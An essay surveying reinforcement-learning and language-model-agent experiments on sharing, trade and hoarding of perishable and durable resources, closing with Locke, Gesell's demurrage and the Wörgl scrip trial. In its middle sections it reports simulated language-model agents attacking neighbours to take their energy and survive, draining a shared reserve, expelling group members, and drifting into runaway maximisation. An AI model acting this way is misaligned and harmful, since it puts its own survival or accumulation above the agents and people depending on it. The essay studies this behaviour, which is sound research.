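Researchers can build a small simulated world and observe what learning agents do with spare food. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, usually each from its own reward. They start by acting more or less at random, with no human habits of generosity or fairness. Any sharing must therefore come from the rewards, the rules of the world and the learning method.

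The learning method makes the results hard to interpret. Agents may fail to share because sharing doesn't increase their reward, or because they never discover that it would increase it considerably. The argument about perishable goods concerns what agents gain from sharing, so a failure to discover sharing is not evidence for that argument.

### Swapping food by a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) built a world called the Trading Game. Four agents collect fruit from patches on one side of a grid and greens from patches on the other. At every step, an agent automatically eats a tenth of a unit of each food it carries. It earns 1 point if it eats both foods and 0.1 if it eats only one. Collecting both in a day is difficult because at night agents lose up to 10 points a step unless they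 stay near a campfire in the middle, so they spend their nights together with little to do. They can put down half a unit of food at a time and pick up what others have put down.

Each morning the game clears away any food on the ground, but carried food doesn't decay, so its retention rate is 1. Garbus and Pollack note that if the patches were larger, agents could gather fruit one day and greens the next and live partly on leftovers, which would make exchange less useful, as the argument's third premise also implies. With the usual patches, agents have little to store, since they can't choose to eat more slowly and five units last only 50 steps, two more than a day and a night together.

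After about 10,000 training iterations (rounds in which the agents update what they have learned), the agents gathered food by day and returned to the fire at night. For another 45,000 iterations, they sat by the fire and ate only what they had gathered themselves. They then began to exchange food, starting with half a unit over three nights and eventually reaching about nine units of each food.

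Weak incentives can't explain the delay. Garbus and Pollack estimate that an agent loses 0.5 points by giving away half a unit of food and gains about 5 by receiving half a unit of the food it lacks. The threshold for reciprocity, *c*/*b*, is therefore about one tenth, and these agents had many chances to meet again on the same night.

In four of the five main runs, the agents formed two pairs that traded cautiously. The partners stood one cell apart, each put down half a unit, and then they changed places. Garbus and Pollack tested this routine by taking control of one agent at a time and trying to cheat its partner, and every partner took back its offer. Acting as outsiders, the researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs. They also kept the usual partners away from the fire to see whether the remaining agents would trade with each other. Some traded almost as much as before and others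 not at all, so learning to trade with one partner didn't reliably make an agent willing to trade with another.

### Free gifts, self-sufficiency and bribes

Some agents gave food away before they learned to trade it. When Garbus and Pollack put six units in each patch of one food and four in each patch of the other, agents with the plentiful food had more than they could eat in time. They lost nothing by dropping some, and this didn't depend on the food rotting. At first they often got nothing back, but agents with the scarcer food then began to give in return, which encouraged larger gifts. This supports Winterhalder and Gurven's suggestion about people, that easy gifts can lead to exchanges in which both sides give up something useful.

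When the researchers removed the night penalty, agents still dropped food they would never eat, but they no longer gathered around the fire and almost none repaid these gifts. Regular exchange had not appeared after ten days of computing.

With a night penalty of 3 instead of 10, agents stayed out after dark to collect both foods for themselves. They traded less, earned less in total and even lost more points to the penalty. They were thus worse off when it was easier to manage alone, as were the two agents who took turns receiving 3 units and 1 when storage improved. But the cause may be different here, because the agents seemed unable to give up foraging alone once they had learned it, even though trading would have earned them more. The penalty also affected both how hard it was to manage alone and how long the agents spent together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

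In the fifth main run, an agent with a whole patch of greens traded with one of two agents that had fruit. It first dropped some greens a little way off, then traded undisturbed while the other fruit-carrier went to collect them. When the researchers stopped it from leaving the greens, the agent that usually collected them got in the way and grabbed food during the exchange. Similar behaviour appeared in three of the ten runs with unequal patches.

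Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, with the loss of a trade taking the place of the harm from a fight. In Blurton Jones's account, a hungry companion gets food because it is worth more to him than to the holder. In this experiment, agents got food because they could spoil a valuable deal, so the gifts look more like bribes.

### Hunger and the discovery of trade

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied a recurring need to eat. In their world, Fruit Market, half the players are good at growing apples but prefer bananas, and the other half are the reverse. An apple grower picks two apples immediately but waits 20 steps on average for two bananas. It earns 8 points for eating a banana and 1 for an apple. Carried fruit doesn't spoil. A player that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point a step until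 it eats.

The agents soon learned to trade under this hunger penalty. They hardly traded without it unless each agent could grow only one kind of fruit, and even then trade took longer to appear.

This may not support the second premise, that need makes future help valuable, because trained agents almost never went hungry and they swapped fruit on the spot instead of helping a partner in the hope of a return. Johanson and colleagues' explanation is that without hunger, agents ate their fruit as soon as they picked it, so they had none left to trade and couldn't discover trading. They also spent much of their time slowly growing the fruit they preferred. Hunger gave them a reason to pick fruit they liked less and carry some in reserve, which they could then try offering to others.

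In this case, hunger encouraged trade by making agents save fruit. They could save only because the fruit lasted, so its durability probably helped them cooperate, contrary to what the hypothesis suggests. If the fruit had rotted within a few steps, hunger might have made no difference.

The agents also needed a safe way to trade. When they could only drop fruit or hand it to a neighbour, they soon stopped doing either. They traded regularly when they could make offers such as one apple for two bananas, because the program swapped the fruit automatically and neither side could cheat. Garbus and Pollack suggest that gifts failed in Fruit Market because its agents, unlike those around the campfire, didn't meet the same partner repeatedly.

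Small changes to the offers or the learning method could also prevent trade. When two offers had to match exactly, 4 of 14 experiments produced little or no trade. When Johanson and colleagues used an older learning algorithm, half the agents never did better than one that stood still and starved, and trade failed to develop. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports a related problem in a game where agents with different skills need food and water and can carry only limited amounts. The agents struggled to learn to collect and distribute supplies, because doing so affected their health only much later. An immediate reward for gaining food or water, and a penalty for losing it, helped a great deal.

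### When a partner's hunger counts

Fruit Market's players could feed themselves. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, studied agents whose partners might starve without help. They trained homeostatic agents. Each agent's drive, *D*, measures how far its energy is from a target level, and its reward at each step is

β(*D* before − *D* after),

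where β is a constant that sets the size of the reward.

The simplest task is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has unlimited food. At each step, it either eats or feeds its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low at each step unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

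In some runs, Yoshida and Man linked the possessor's drive to its partner's:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + *wD*(partner), with *w* = 0.5.

This *w* is the possessor's stake in its partner, which Aktipis calls *k*, not the chance of meeting again. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when its energy is low. If a possessor with high energy feeds a partner with low energy, it runs a one-in-ten risk of dropping to low energy itself, while the partner is certain to recover. The partner's need is therefore ten times the possessor's (*d* = 10). By Aktipis's rule, *k* > 1/*d*, giving is worthwhile over the next step if *w* exceeds 0.1.

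Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | Possessor sees partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in possessor's | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely fed its partner |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | It rarely fed its partner |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It fed its partner often, whether or not the partner was low |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It fed its partner mostly when the partner was low |

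Neither the possessor's own need nor the sight of its partner's need led to sharing. But the design ruled out reciprocity because the partner could never repay a gift, and the partner could not steal or beg either.

Even the partner's death barely reduced the possessor's reward. It ended the run for both agents, but the reward depends only on changes in drive. A possessor that keeps its energy high gets no reward from one step to the next, so it loses nothing if the run stops. Bats and herders have a reason to keep a partner alive partly because they themselves benefit from living longer, which these agents did not.

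Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, also let the possessor learn to judge its partner's energy from outward signals, by first learning how its own signals changed with its energy. In a task where the possessor had to carry food along a row of five cells, runs averaged about 350 steps when it could only read its partner's state, and between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps when that state also affected its drive.

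Both papers include a fairer test of reciprocity, in which two agents move around a two-dimensional field and both can gather, eat and pass food. At each step, each agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it, so a rescued agent could later repay the favour. The agents still didn't learn to help each other unless their drives were linked, even though they shared one neural network and so if one had learned to help, the other would have too.

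However, the agents were probably too impatient for reciprocity to appear. Their discount factor was 0.99 per step, so they gave almost no weight to a rescue 2,000 steps away. As a rough guide, the earlier condition for bats that take turns going hungry implies that, with a weight of 0.99 on the next step and a 1-in-2,000 chance of needing help, a rescue is worthwhile only if the rescuer loses less than about 5% of what the partner gains. More frequent accidents or more patient agents would make a better test. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions for self-interested learners to cooperate, and finds that they can if they value the future enough compared with a short-term temptation.

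The success of linked drives is less surprising, because the researchers had made the partner's welfare part of the possessor's reward. Linking drives is a way to design agents that share, but the result doesn't show that need leads agents to care about one another.

### Greed and shared resources

In many earlier experiments, the agents had no recurring need such as hunger. In 2017, Julien Perolat, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to collect apples that grew back faster when more apples were left nearby. As the agents became better at collecting, they stripped the trees. Later they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed rivals, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were picking them. An agent earned its reward as soon as it took an apple. It could not store apples and was never sated, so the experiment tested greed but not hunger or hoarding.

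Later work added other social problems, such as free-riding. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears pollution from a river, and agents can fine those who eat without helping. Garbus and Pollack report that agents overcame free-riding when researchers combined the fines with another mechanism, such as reputation or an aversion to inequality.

More recent studies have included agents' need for resources. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024) compares greedy agents, which gather all the time, with moderate ones, which gather only when they need energy to survive. On its simulated pasture, greedy foraging uses up the food faster than it can regrow, so only moderate agents can last. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) lets agents protect resources as well as harvest them,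 to study how domestication might begin.

Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, tests need, greed and sharing separately. In one task, an agent loses points if it has eaten either too little or too much. In another, food regrows more slowly when little is left. In a third, two agents share a single tile of food that never runs out, but only one can eat at a time. Each earns points when it lets the other eat, and loses points if it goes hungry itself. The table shows average scores when the layout changed between training and testing:

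| Task | Random actions | Trained agents | Simple handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating neither too little nor too much | −91 | −91 to −92 | 8 |
| Letting food regrow | 9 | 0.2 to 5 | 0.6 |
| Sharing one food tile | −87 | −82 to −90 | 42 |

The random agent did best at letting food regrow because it took a while to find any, which gave the food time to spread. In the sharing task, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, scored 11 in its only run. Some trained agents did much better at sharing when the layout stayed the same, but even the best averaged about −4.

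Rewarding these agents for letting others eat was not enough to make them share well. But their low scores are weak evidence about cooperation, because most of the same methods did no better than chance when a single agent had to eat in moderation.

### The missing test

None of these experiments on sharing or trade varied how long stored food keeps.

| Experiment | What decays | What recurs | What agents can store | What the researchers varied |
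|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbus and Pollack | Food on the ground, every morning | Eating at every step | Food, without loss | Night penalty, size of patches |
| Johanson and colleagues | Nothing | Hunger after 30 steps | Fruit, without loss | Hunger, ways to trade, supply of fruit |
| Yoshida and Man | The agents' energy | Need for energy | At most one piece of food | Seeing a partner's need, linking drives |
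| Pihlakas, sharing task | Nothing | Hunger | Only what they have eaten | Learning method, layout |

A brief search for newer work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which self-interested agents played the same game with food that spoiled at different rates, though one may exist. *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment, which trained six simulated relief centres to keep perishable supplies or send them to one another. With sharing, the worst-served centre met 36% of its demand on average, compared with 24% without it. But all supplies lasted seven days, and every centre received the same reward, so none could gain by hoarding at the others' expense. *Adaptive Inventory Strategies using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Agri-Food Supply Chains* (2025) varies perishability but measures its effect on inventory costs.

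The missing test could combine the campfire with the earlier model of two agents who take turns receiving 3 units and 1. Each agent would decide how much to eat, give away or keep, and each extra unit eaten would bring less reward than the last. Only a fraction *s* of what an agent kept would remain the next day. Different groups would play with *s* set to 0, 0.7, 0.9 or 1.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and the Trading Game's 48-step day, the agents would weight a reward tomorrow about 0.62 times as much as the same reward today. For agents with almost the same patience, the earlier model predicts equal sharing up to about *s* = 0.7 and gifts half as large at *s* = 1. If decay were necessary for cooperation, the gifts would disappear at *s* = 1.

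If every group is trained from scratch, a failure to share could mean either that sharing is less rewarding or that the agents never discovered it. Some groups should therefore learn to share at *s* = 0.7 before the researchers change the retention rate. If these groups keep sharing at *s* = 1 but new groups never start, lossless storage makes sharing harder to discover rather than less rewarding. Fruit Market suggests that durable food could instead help new groups discover exchange.

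Because decay destroys food, it could make some groups poorer as well as more willing to give. To separate the two effects, the researchers could add as much food to later harvests as had rotted. Other groups could have food that never rots but a limit on how much each agent can carry, as Garbus and Pollack suggest for future work. Food above the limit would be useless to its holder.

A further version could replace private stores with a common one. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a possible model. In its foraging task, an agent can eat its food or deliver it to a landmark. Delivering it keeps the whole group going for longer but earns the agent no reward.

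The researchers could also test need by running every retention rate with and without a hunger penalty. Twenty runs of each combination would make 160 runs. In the Trading Game, agents took up to four days on a single graphics card to learn to trade reliably. At that speed, 40 cards could finish the experiment in 16 days.

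## Experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents can share on their first turn, whereas reinforcement-learning agents may train for days before they first trade, because language models have already learned from a vast amount of writing in which people share, bargain and steal. This makes experiments much quicker but harder to interpret, because an agent that gives away food may be responding to its situation or doing what people in its training text would do.

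### Habits learned from people

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, argue that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models absorb this reasoning as they learn to predict text. Models could pick up norms of sharing the same way. If hunger shaped human generosity over many generations, a model may have learned some of that generosity even though it doesn't need food. Developers also train most models to be helpful, which may add to it.

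The amount an agent shares in one setting is weak evidence that the setting rewards sharing. A change in sharing is better evidence if the researchers changed only the incentives, but the model may still be imitating what people write about how they act when food runs short. This hardly matters for predicting behaviour in situations that people often write about, but it matters more for an agent that holds a million credits and never gets hungry, because nobody has written from experience of that.

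Instructions can also outweigh incentives. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) asked models to vote on a law that would remove one agent from a group. The share of votes favouring the voter's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on a sentence added to the prompt.

Incentives may still affect agents indirectly, through the people who instruct them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for social dilemmas, half prompted with words such as "altruistic" and half with words such as "selfish". They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of users whose agents earned more. In larger groups, selfish agents took over and the whole population did badly. An agent that shares regardless of its incentives may therefore lose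 its users to one that doesn't.

### Paying to think

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a world in which agents use up energy by producing text. It has five small models, with 4 to 9 billion weights each. An agent that produces *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) pays

0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *S* is its size in billions of weights. In each round, it can answer an exam question for a reward of 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, give energy to another agent, or do nothing. An agent that reaches zero stops until another agent donates. Unspent energy doesn't decay.

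Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. They ran each version five times, for 30 rounds each time.

| Model | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Rounds active, group goal | Share of actions spent donating, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
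| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated anything under the own-energy goal. The agents had little reason to help each other, so this may not reflect the selfishness that the hypothesis predicts. The three smallest never ran out of energy and so didn't need rescuing. The two largest ran out in every run, and earned only 55 and 38 units for every 100 they spent. A donor would have revived a competitor for the same jobs and probably never received energy in return.

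With the group goal, almost all donations went to the two largest models. Gemma gave so much that it ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The donations did little for the group goal. The largest models still regained less than half of the energy they used, and the five agents together were active for 112 of a possible 150 rounds, compared with 109 when they were selfish. The donors may have misjudged how useful the larger models were. They may also have learned from human text that a good teammate revives a colleague who is out of action.

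In another version, the researchers removed √*S* from the formula for energy use per token. This halved the smallest models' energy use per token and cut the largest model's by two thirds. No agent ran out of energy. The agents had more to spare than before, but none donated under either goal, so a surplus alone did not make them share. When the researchers instead kept the original formula and halved the number of jobs, the largest models still ran out and the others still donated.

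The gifts therefore depended on need, but this doesn't show that agents valued a partner for its future help, which is the argument's second premise. Moving energy between two active agents leaves the group's total unchanged and uses up the donor's turn, so an agent that followed only the group goal would stop donating once nobody needed reviving. A better test of the premise would use selfish agents of equal ability whose luck varied, so that each might need rescuing by the others, as happens among vampire bats.

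The gifts also show that agents can make sacrifices even when what they give away would not have perished. But their group goal already included caring about one another's energy, much as Yoshida and Man linked agents' drives.

### When the food runs out

Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no goal. The agents live on a grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. They can eat food that provides 50 units, give energy away, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies.

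This constant drain takes the same amount from rich and poor agents, so it is a recurring need rather than a form of decay. Stored energy in this world does not decay, and agents can build up large reserves. An agent with 343 units can stay still for about 343 steps. If it also lost 5% of its store at each step, it would last only about 57.

To study reproduction, the researchers gave copies of GPT-4o-mini plenty of food and no way to share or attack. The population grew exponentially. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a sizeable minority saved much more before doing so.

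The researchers then allowed sharing and attacks and limited the population to 60. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to share less when it attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini kept trying to reproduce and shared little, but it stopped exploring once it had plenty of energy.

In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and there was no food. The researchers repeated the test after adding a sentence that described the agent as a player in a simulation game.

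| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Attack, "game" wording | Sharing, "game" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

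All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and wording. With so few trials, even a change as large as the fall in GPT-4o's attacks from five to one would happen about one time in twelve if the wording made no difference.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's generosity is hard to explain by incentives. Both agents began with the same amount of energy, so a first gift took as much from the giver as it gave the recipient. With no food to find, neither was likely to be in a better position to return a favour later. An attack, by contrast, could roughly double the attacker's remaining life. A learned habit of generosity seems a more likely explanation.

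GPT-4o shared often when there was food and never when there wasn't. Severe need may have made it less cooperative, as it might a starving bat with nothing to lose, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated world of language-model agents, agents shared energy in every condition but were most aggressive when food was plentiful.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they class as larger, never attacked in the test without food. The agents also did not always put survival first. When the researchers told them to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to get it every time, while GPT-4o did so in a third of the trials.

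### Draining a shared reserve

Other experiments give agents a shared resource that they can use up. An early example, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents must limit how much they take from a resource such as a fishery. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

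*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of scarcity. Four copies of the same model each managed one household. Each household generated 7.25 kWh of electricity by day and used 10 kWh at night, leaving it 2.75 kWh short. It had its own battery and could also draw on a reserve that all four shared. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled fastest when half full.

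The researchers told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply and warned that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone. In the main comparison, they changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows the reserve's average shortfall below half full over 24 rounds, on a scale from 0 (never below half) to 1 (always empty). The households together were 11 kWh short each night.

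| Model | Reserve can regain 13.75 kWh a day | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve while it could meet their needs and overused it as soon as it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could easily have avoided this, because the initial gap between what they needed and what the reserve could regain was 1.83 kWh a day, or less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, and each household could switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time use.

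The agents weren't hoarding, because the rules drained each agent's own battery before letting the agent draw on the reserve, and limited the draw to what the agent still needed that night. Because the need recurred, every agent had reason both to protect the reserve for later and to draw on it now.

Reciprocity could hardly have helped, because the agents couldn't communicate or see who had taken what. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if their discount factor were 0.95 a round. At 0.90, they would have drained it about as badly as the models did. The models may have discounted the future too heavily or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. Letting them reason longer reduced Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10 but didn't help the other two.

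### Savings, norms and a common treasury

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fishing simulation in which agents could save for themselves. Ten agents acted as villagers who shared a lake, and each had to eat a fixed amount every day. Anything they caught beyond that stayed in their savings without loss, and a villager whose savings fell below zero starved. The villagers could punish one another and vote on a shared policy. A run ended when the first villager starved, when the fish ran out or after 50 rounds.

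The researchers varied how fast the fish multiplied and whether the villagers began with altruistic or selfish principles. In the harsh environment, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they began as altruists, while smaller models collapsed early either way. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better when they began selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

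In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival, while the starting principles accounted for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's villagers had proposed by round 40 that everyone contribute part of their savings to a common pool, according to ability, to keep the others alive. This resembles the Maasai rule of giving if able, but the simulation gave villagers no way to make such contributions.

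Rehm's version of GovSim lets five agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them for 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round and has a private account for savings. If its catch and savings can't cover its needs, it leaves the game for good.

When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without starvation in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest condition, five agents needed 35 fish a round, but the lake could eventually sustain a catch of only 28. Only 2.5% of the groups that could make laws succeeded, and none of the other groups did.

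Rehm then gave some of the groups in the harshest condition a common treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of seven fish for 14 rounds. The groups had to pass a law to distribute it. Their success rate rose to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Groups without a treasury succeeded equally often when the models reasoned for longer, but all eleven successful groups removed members.

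The common treasury thus reduced conflict between agents who needed the same fish. It did this by feeding them, whereas the common store in Ábrahám and Laczó's model gives agents something to lose if they leave. The groups were given the treasury, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have built one themselves.

None of these studies compares shared stores with private ones of the same size. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a design in which four agents each have their own power and also share a battery. But its three scenarios increase both stores together, from 10 units each to 15 and then 30, so comparing them can't show which store matters.

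### A town where grants stayed in the bank

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents could work, shop, run businesses and set prices and wages. Money didn't lose value, and the total amount changed only when tourists spent money or the government paid out or collected it.

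Money failed to circulate in two experiments. When tourists arrived twelve times as often, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose by only 3% and owners changed the price of about one menu item in 300. In the other experiment, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, these agents still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

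Idle household balances explain why the grants brought so little business to anyone else, but not why wages stayed flat, because the tourists' money stopped at the businesses before it reached the workers. Owners could change prices but did so only about 18 times among 28,000 actions in a run. Regmi and colleagues say the fixed prices are partly due to the simulation's design.

Agents may hold on to a grant for reasons other than greed. The typical agent had about 24,000 rupees, while agents without a grant spent about 1,900 in those thirteen days. At that rate, the typical agent could have lived on its savings for more than five months without working. Regmi and colleagues cite studies in which human households spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall, but a person with five months' savings might also leave most of a windfall in the bank for two weeks.

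Of the agents in this section, these come closest to the argument's fourth premise. Their money kept its value, and although they could buy food, the paper mentions no harm from going without it. But the researchers didn't test whether the agents would spend more if their money lost value or if they got hungry. They also didn't measure gifts, so the result concerns spending rather than help.

The agents also had little chance to build relationships. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The grant experiment used only one model, Qwen3.8-27B. In other runs, replacing it with gpt-oss-20b reduced median wealth by 23% and made agents much more likely to move up or down the wealth ranking. Some of the saving may therefore be specific to Qwen3.8-27B.

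### When enough becomes more

A large balance alone doesn't show whether an agent would stop once it had enough or keep accumulating. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether language models can keep to a target when too much is as bad as too little. The tests are long enough to show whether a model that starts well later changes its behaviour.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that language models sometimes switch from balancing several quantities to maximising one without limit. They had expected this problem mainly in reinforcement-learning agents and found it strange that language models had it too.

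An agent that keeps to its target gains by giving away any excess, like the agent with too many paperclips. If it later slips into treating more as better, the same gift becomes a loss, even though its instructions and storage haven't changed. A short experiment could therefore make an agent look more willing to share than it would be after months of work. However, the tests concern how a model manages its own quantities, and don't show how often such a slip would make it refuse to help another agent.

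### Comparing the experiments

| Study | What agents can store | What decays | What need recurs | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | Energy, without loss | Nothing | Energy to produce text | Goals, costs, number of jobs | No gifts when no agent ran out |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy, without loss | Nothing | Energy at every step | Model, food supply, wording | Sharing and attacks differed greatly between models |
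| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Electricity, privately and in common | The shared reserve's capacity, with heavy use | Electricity every night | Refill rate, length of reasoning | Overuse once needs exceeded the refill rate |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fish, without loss | Nothing | Food every day | Growth of fish, starting principles, model | Altruists lasted longer only in some conditions |
| Rehm | Fish, privately and in common | The lake's capacity, in the two scarcer conditions | Seven fish a round | Scarcity, law-making, treasury | A treasury helped groups keep all their members |
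| Regmi and colleagues | Money, without loss | Nothing | None described | Tourists, grants, model | Agents kept almost all of their grants |

None of these studies varied how quickly privately stored resources perish, so none directly tested whether lossless storage weakens cooperation. They provide more evidence about how agents respond to need. Agents gave energy to others that had run out, but they also attacked one another or drained a common reserve when there wasn't enough for everyone.

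The results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these researchers tested. Hansen and colleagues used models small enough to run on their own computers, and Masumori and Ikegami used models released in 2024 and 2025. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mostly used small, cheap versions of newer models.

It is also unclear in which direction stronger models would differ. Larger models managed the harsh fishery better, but longer reasoning protected the electricity reserve in only one of three models. In Rehm's experiment, longer reasoning helped groups survive by making them more willing to expel members, so agents that plan better may cope better with scarcity without being more generous.

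## Expiring money, pooled reserves and linked needs

Designers can decide how long an agent's credits last and what happens when it runs out. They could therefore try to recreate the incentives that spoilage and hunger give people by making credits expire, pooling agents' reserves or building needs into the agents.

### Money that rots

In *Second Treatise* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that people may fairly gather only as much as they can use before it spoils. In his view, someone who lets fruit or venison rot has taken a neighbour's share. A person may give away surplus apples, or barter plums that would rot in a week for nuts that keep for a year. Someone who then swaps the nuts for a piece of metal can keep the metal for life without wasting anything.

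Money thus removed the limit. Locke imagined an island with a hundred families, far more land than they needed and nothing that could serve as money. Nobody there would have a reason to farm more than their family could use. Once people have money, they start enlarging their estates.

Locke's rule concerns fairness, so it doesn't predict that people with perishable goods will be generous. They can obey it by trading the goods for something that lasts.

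Silvio Gesell, a German merchant who lived through a severe depression in Argentina around 1890, wanted to make money perishable. *A sustainable miracle?* (September, 2026) quotes his demand for money that "rots like potatoes, rusts like iron, evaporates like ether". Under his plan, banknotes would lose a thousandth of their value each week, or about 5% a year, unless the holder bought stamps and stuck them on. Economists call such a charge on holding money demurrage.

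In theory, even a small charge on savings can let agents sustain larger gifts. The two agents in the example take turns receiving 3 units and 1. If their savings lose nothing otherwise, a charge of 1% per period raises the largest gift they can sustain from 0.89 units to 1 when their discount factor is 0.9, and from 0.50 to 0.60 when it is 0.6.

But the charge works only if someone who leaves has no better way to save. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), thought the idea behind Gesell's plan was sound, but expected people to switch to bank deposits, foreign money, jewellery and precious metals. *From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest* argues that Keynes was mistaken about the plan's defects, but the best-known trial of the idea gives his objection some support.

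### The Wörgl trial

In July 1932, the Austrian town of Wörgl had about 4,300 inhabitants, 350 of them unemployed, and residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in taxes. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, was a follower of Gesell. The town printed 32,000 schillings' worth of notes, which lost 1% of their value each month unless the holder bought a stamp. The town used the notes to pay part of its workers' wages and accepted them for taxes. Holders could exchange the notes for ordinary schillings for a 2% fee.

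September reports that no more than about 8,000 schillings' worth of the notes circulated at once. They returned to Wörgl as taxes so quickly that the town could spend them repeatedly, and they paid for much of the roughly 100,000 schillings' worth of roads, street lights and other public works. Unemployment in the town fell by a quarter while it rose by 19% in Austria as a whole. In June 1933, the mayor presented the scheme to 170 other mayors. The central bank then banned the notes to protect its monopoly, and the town withdrew them that September.

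Ernst Bundsmann, a professor at Innsbruck, called the experiment a bluff because the town's total revenue had fallen from 319,731 schillings in 1931 to 315,356 in 1932. Unterguggenberger, in *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment*, replied that the town's share of federal and provincial taxes had dropped by almost 29,000 schillings, and that the 1931 figure included a one-off payment of about 76,000. Adjusted for both, revenue rose by about 101,000 schillings. However, residents paid off 77,327 schillings of old tax debts in 1932, which may explain most of the rise. By the mayor's own account, outside subsidies also helped to pay for the works.

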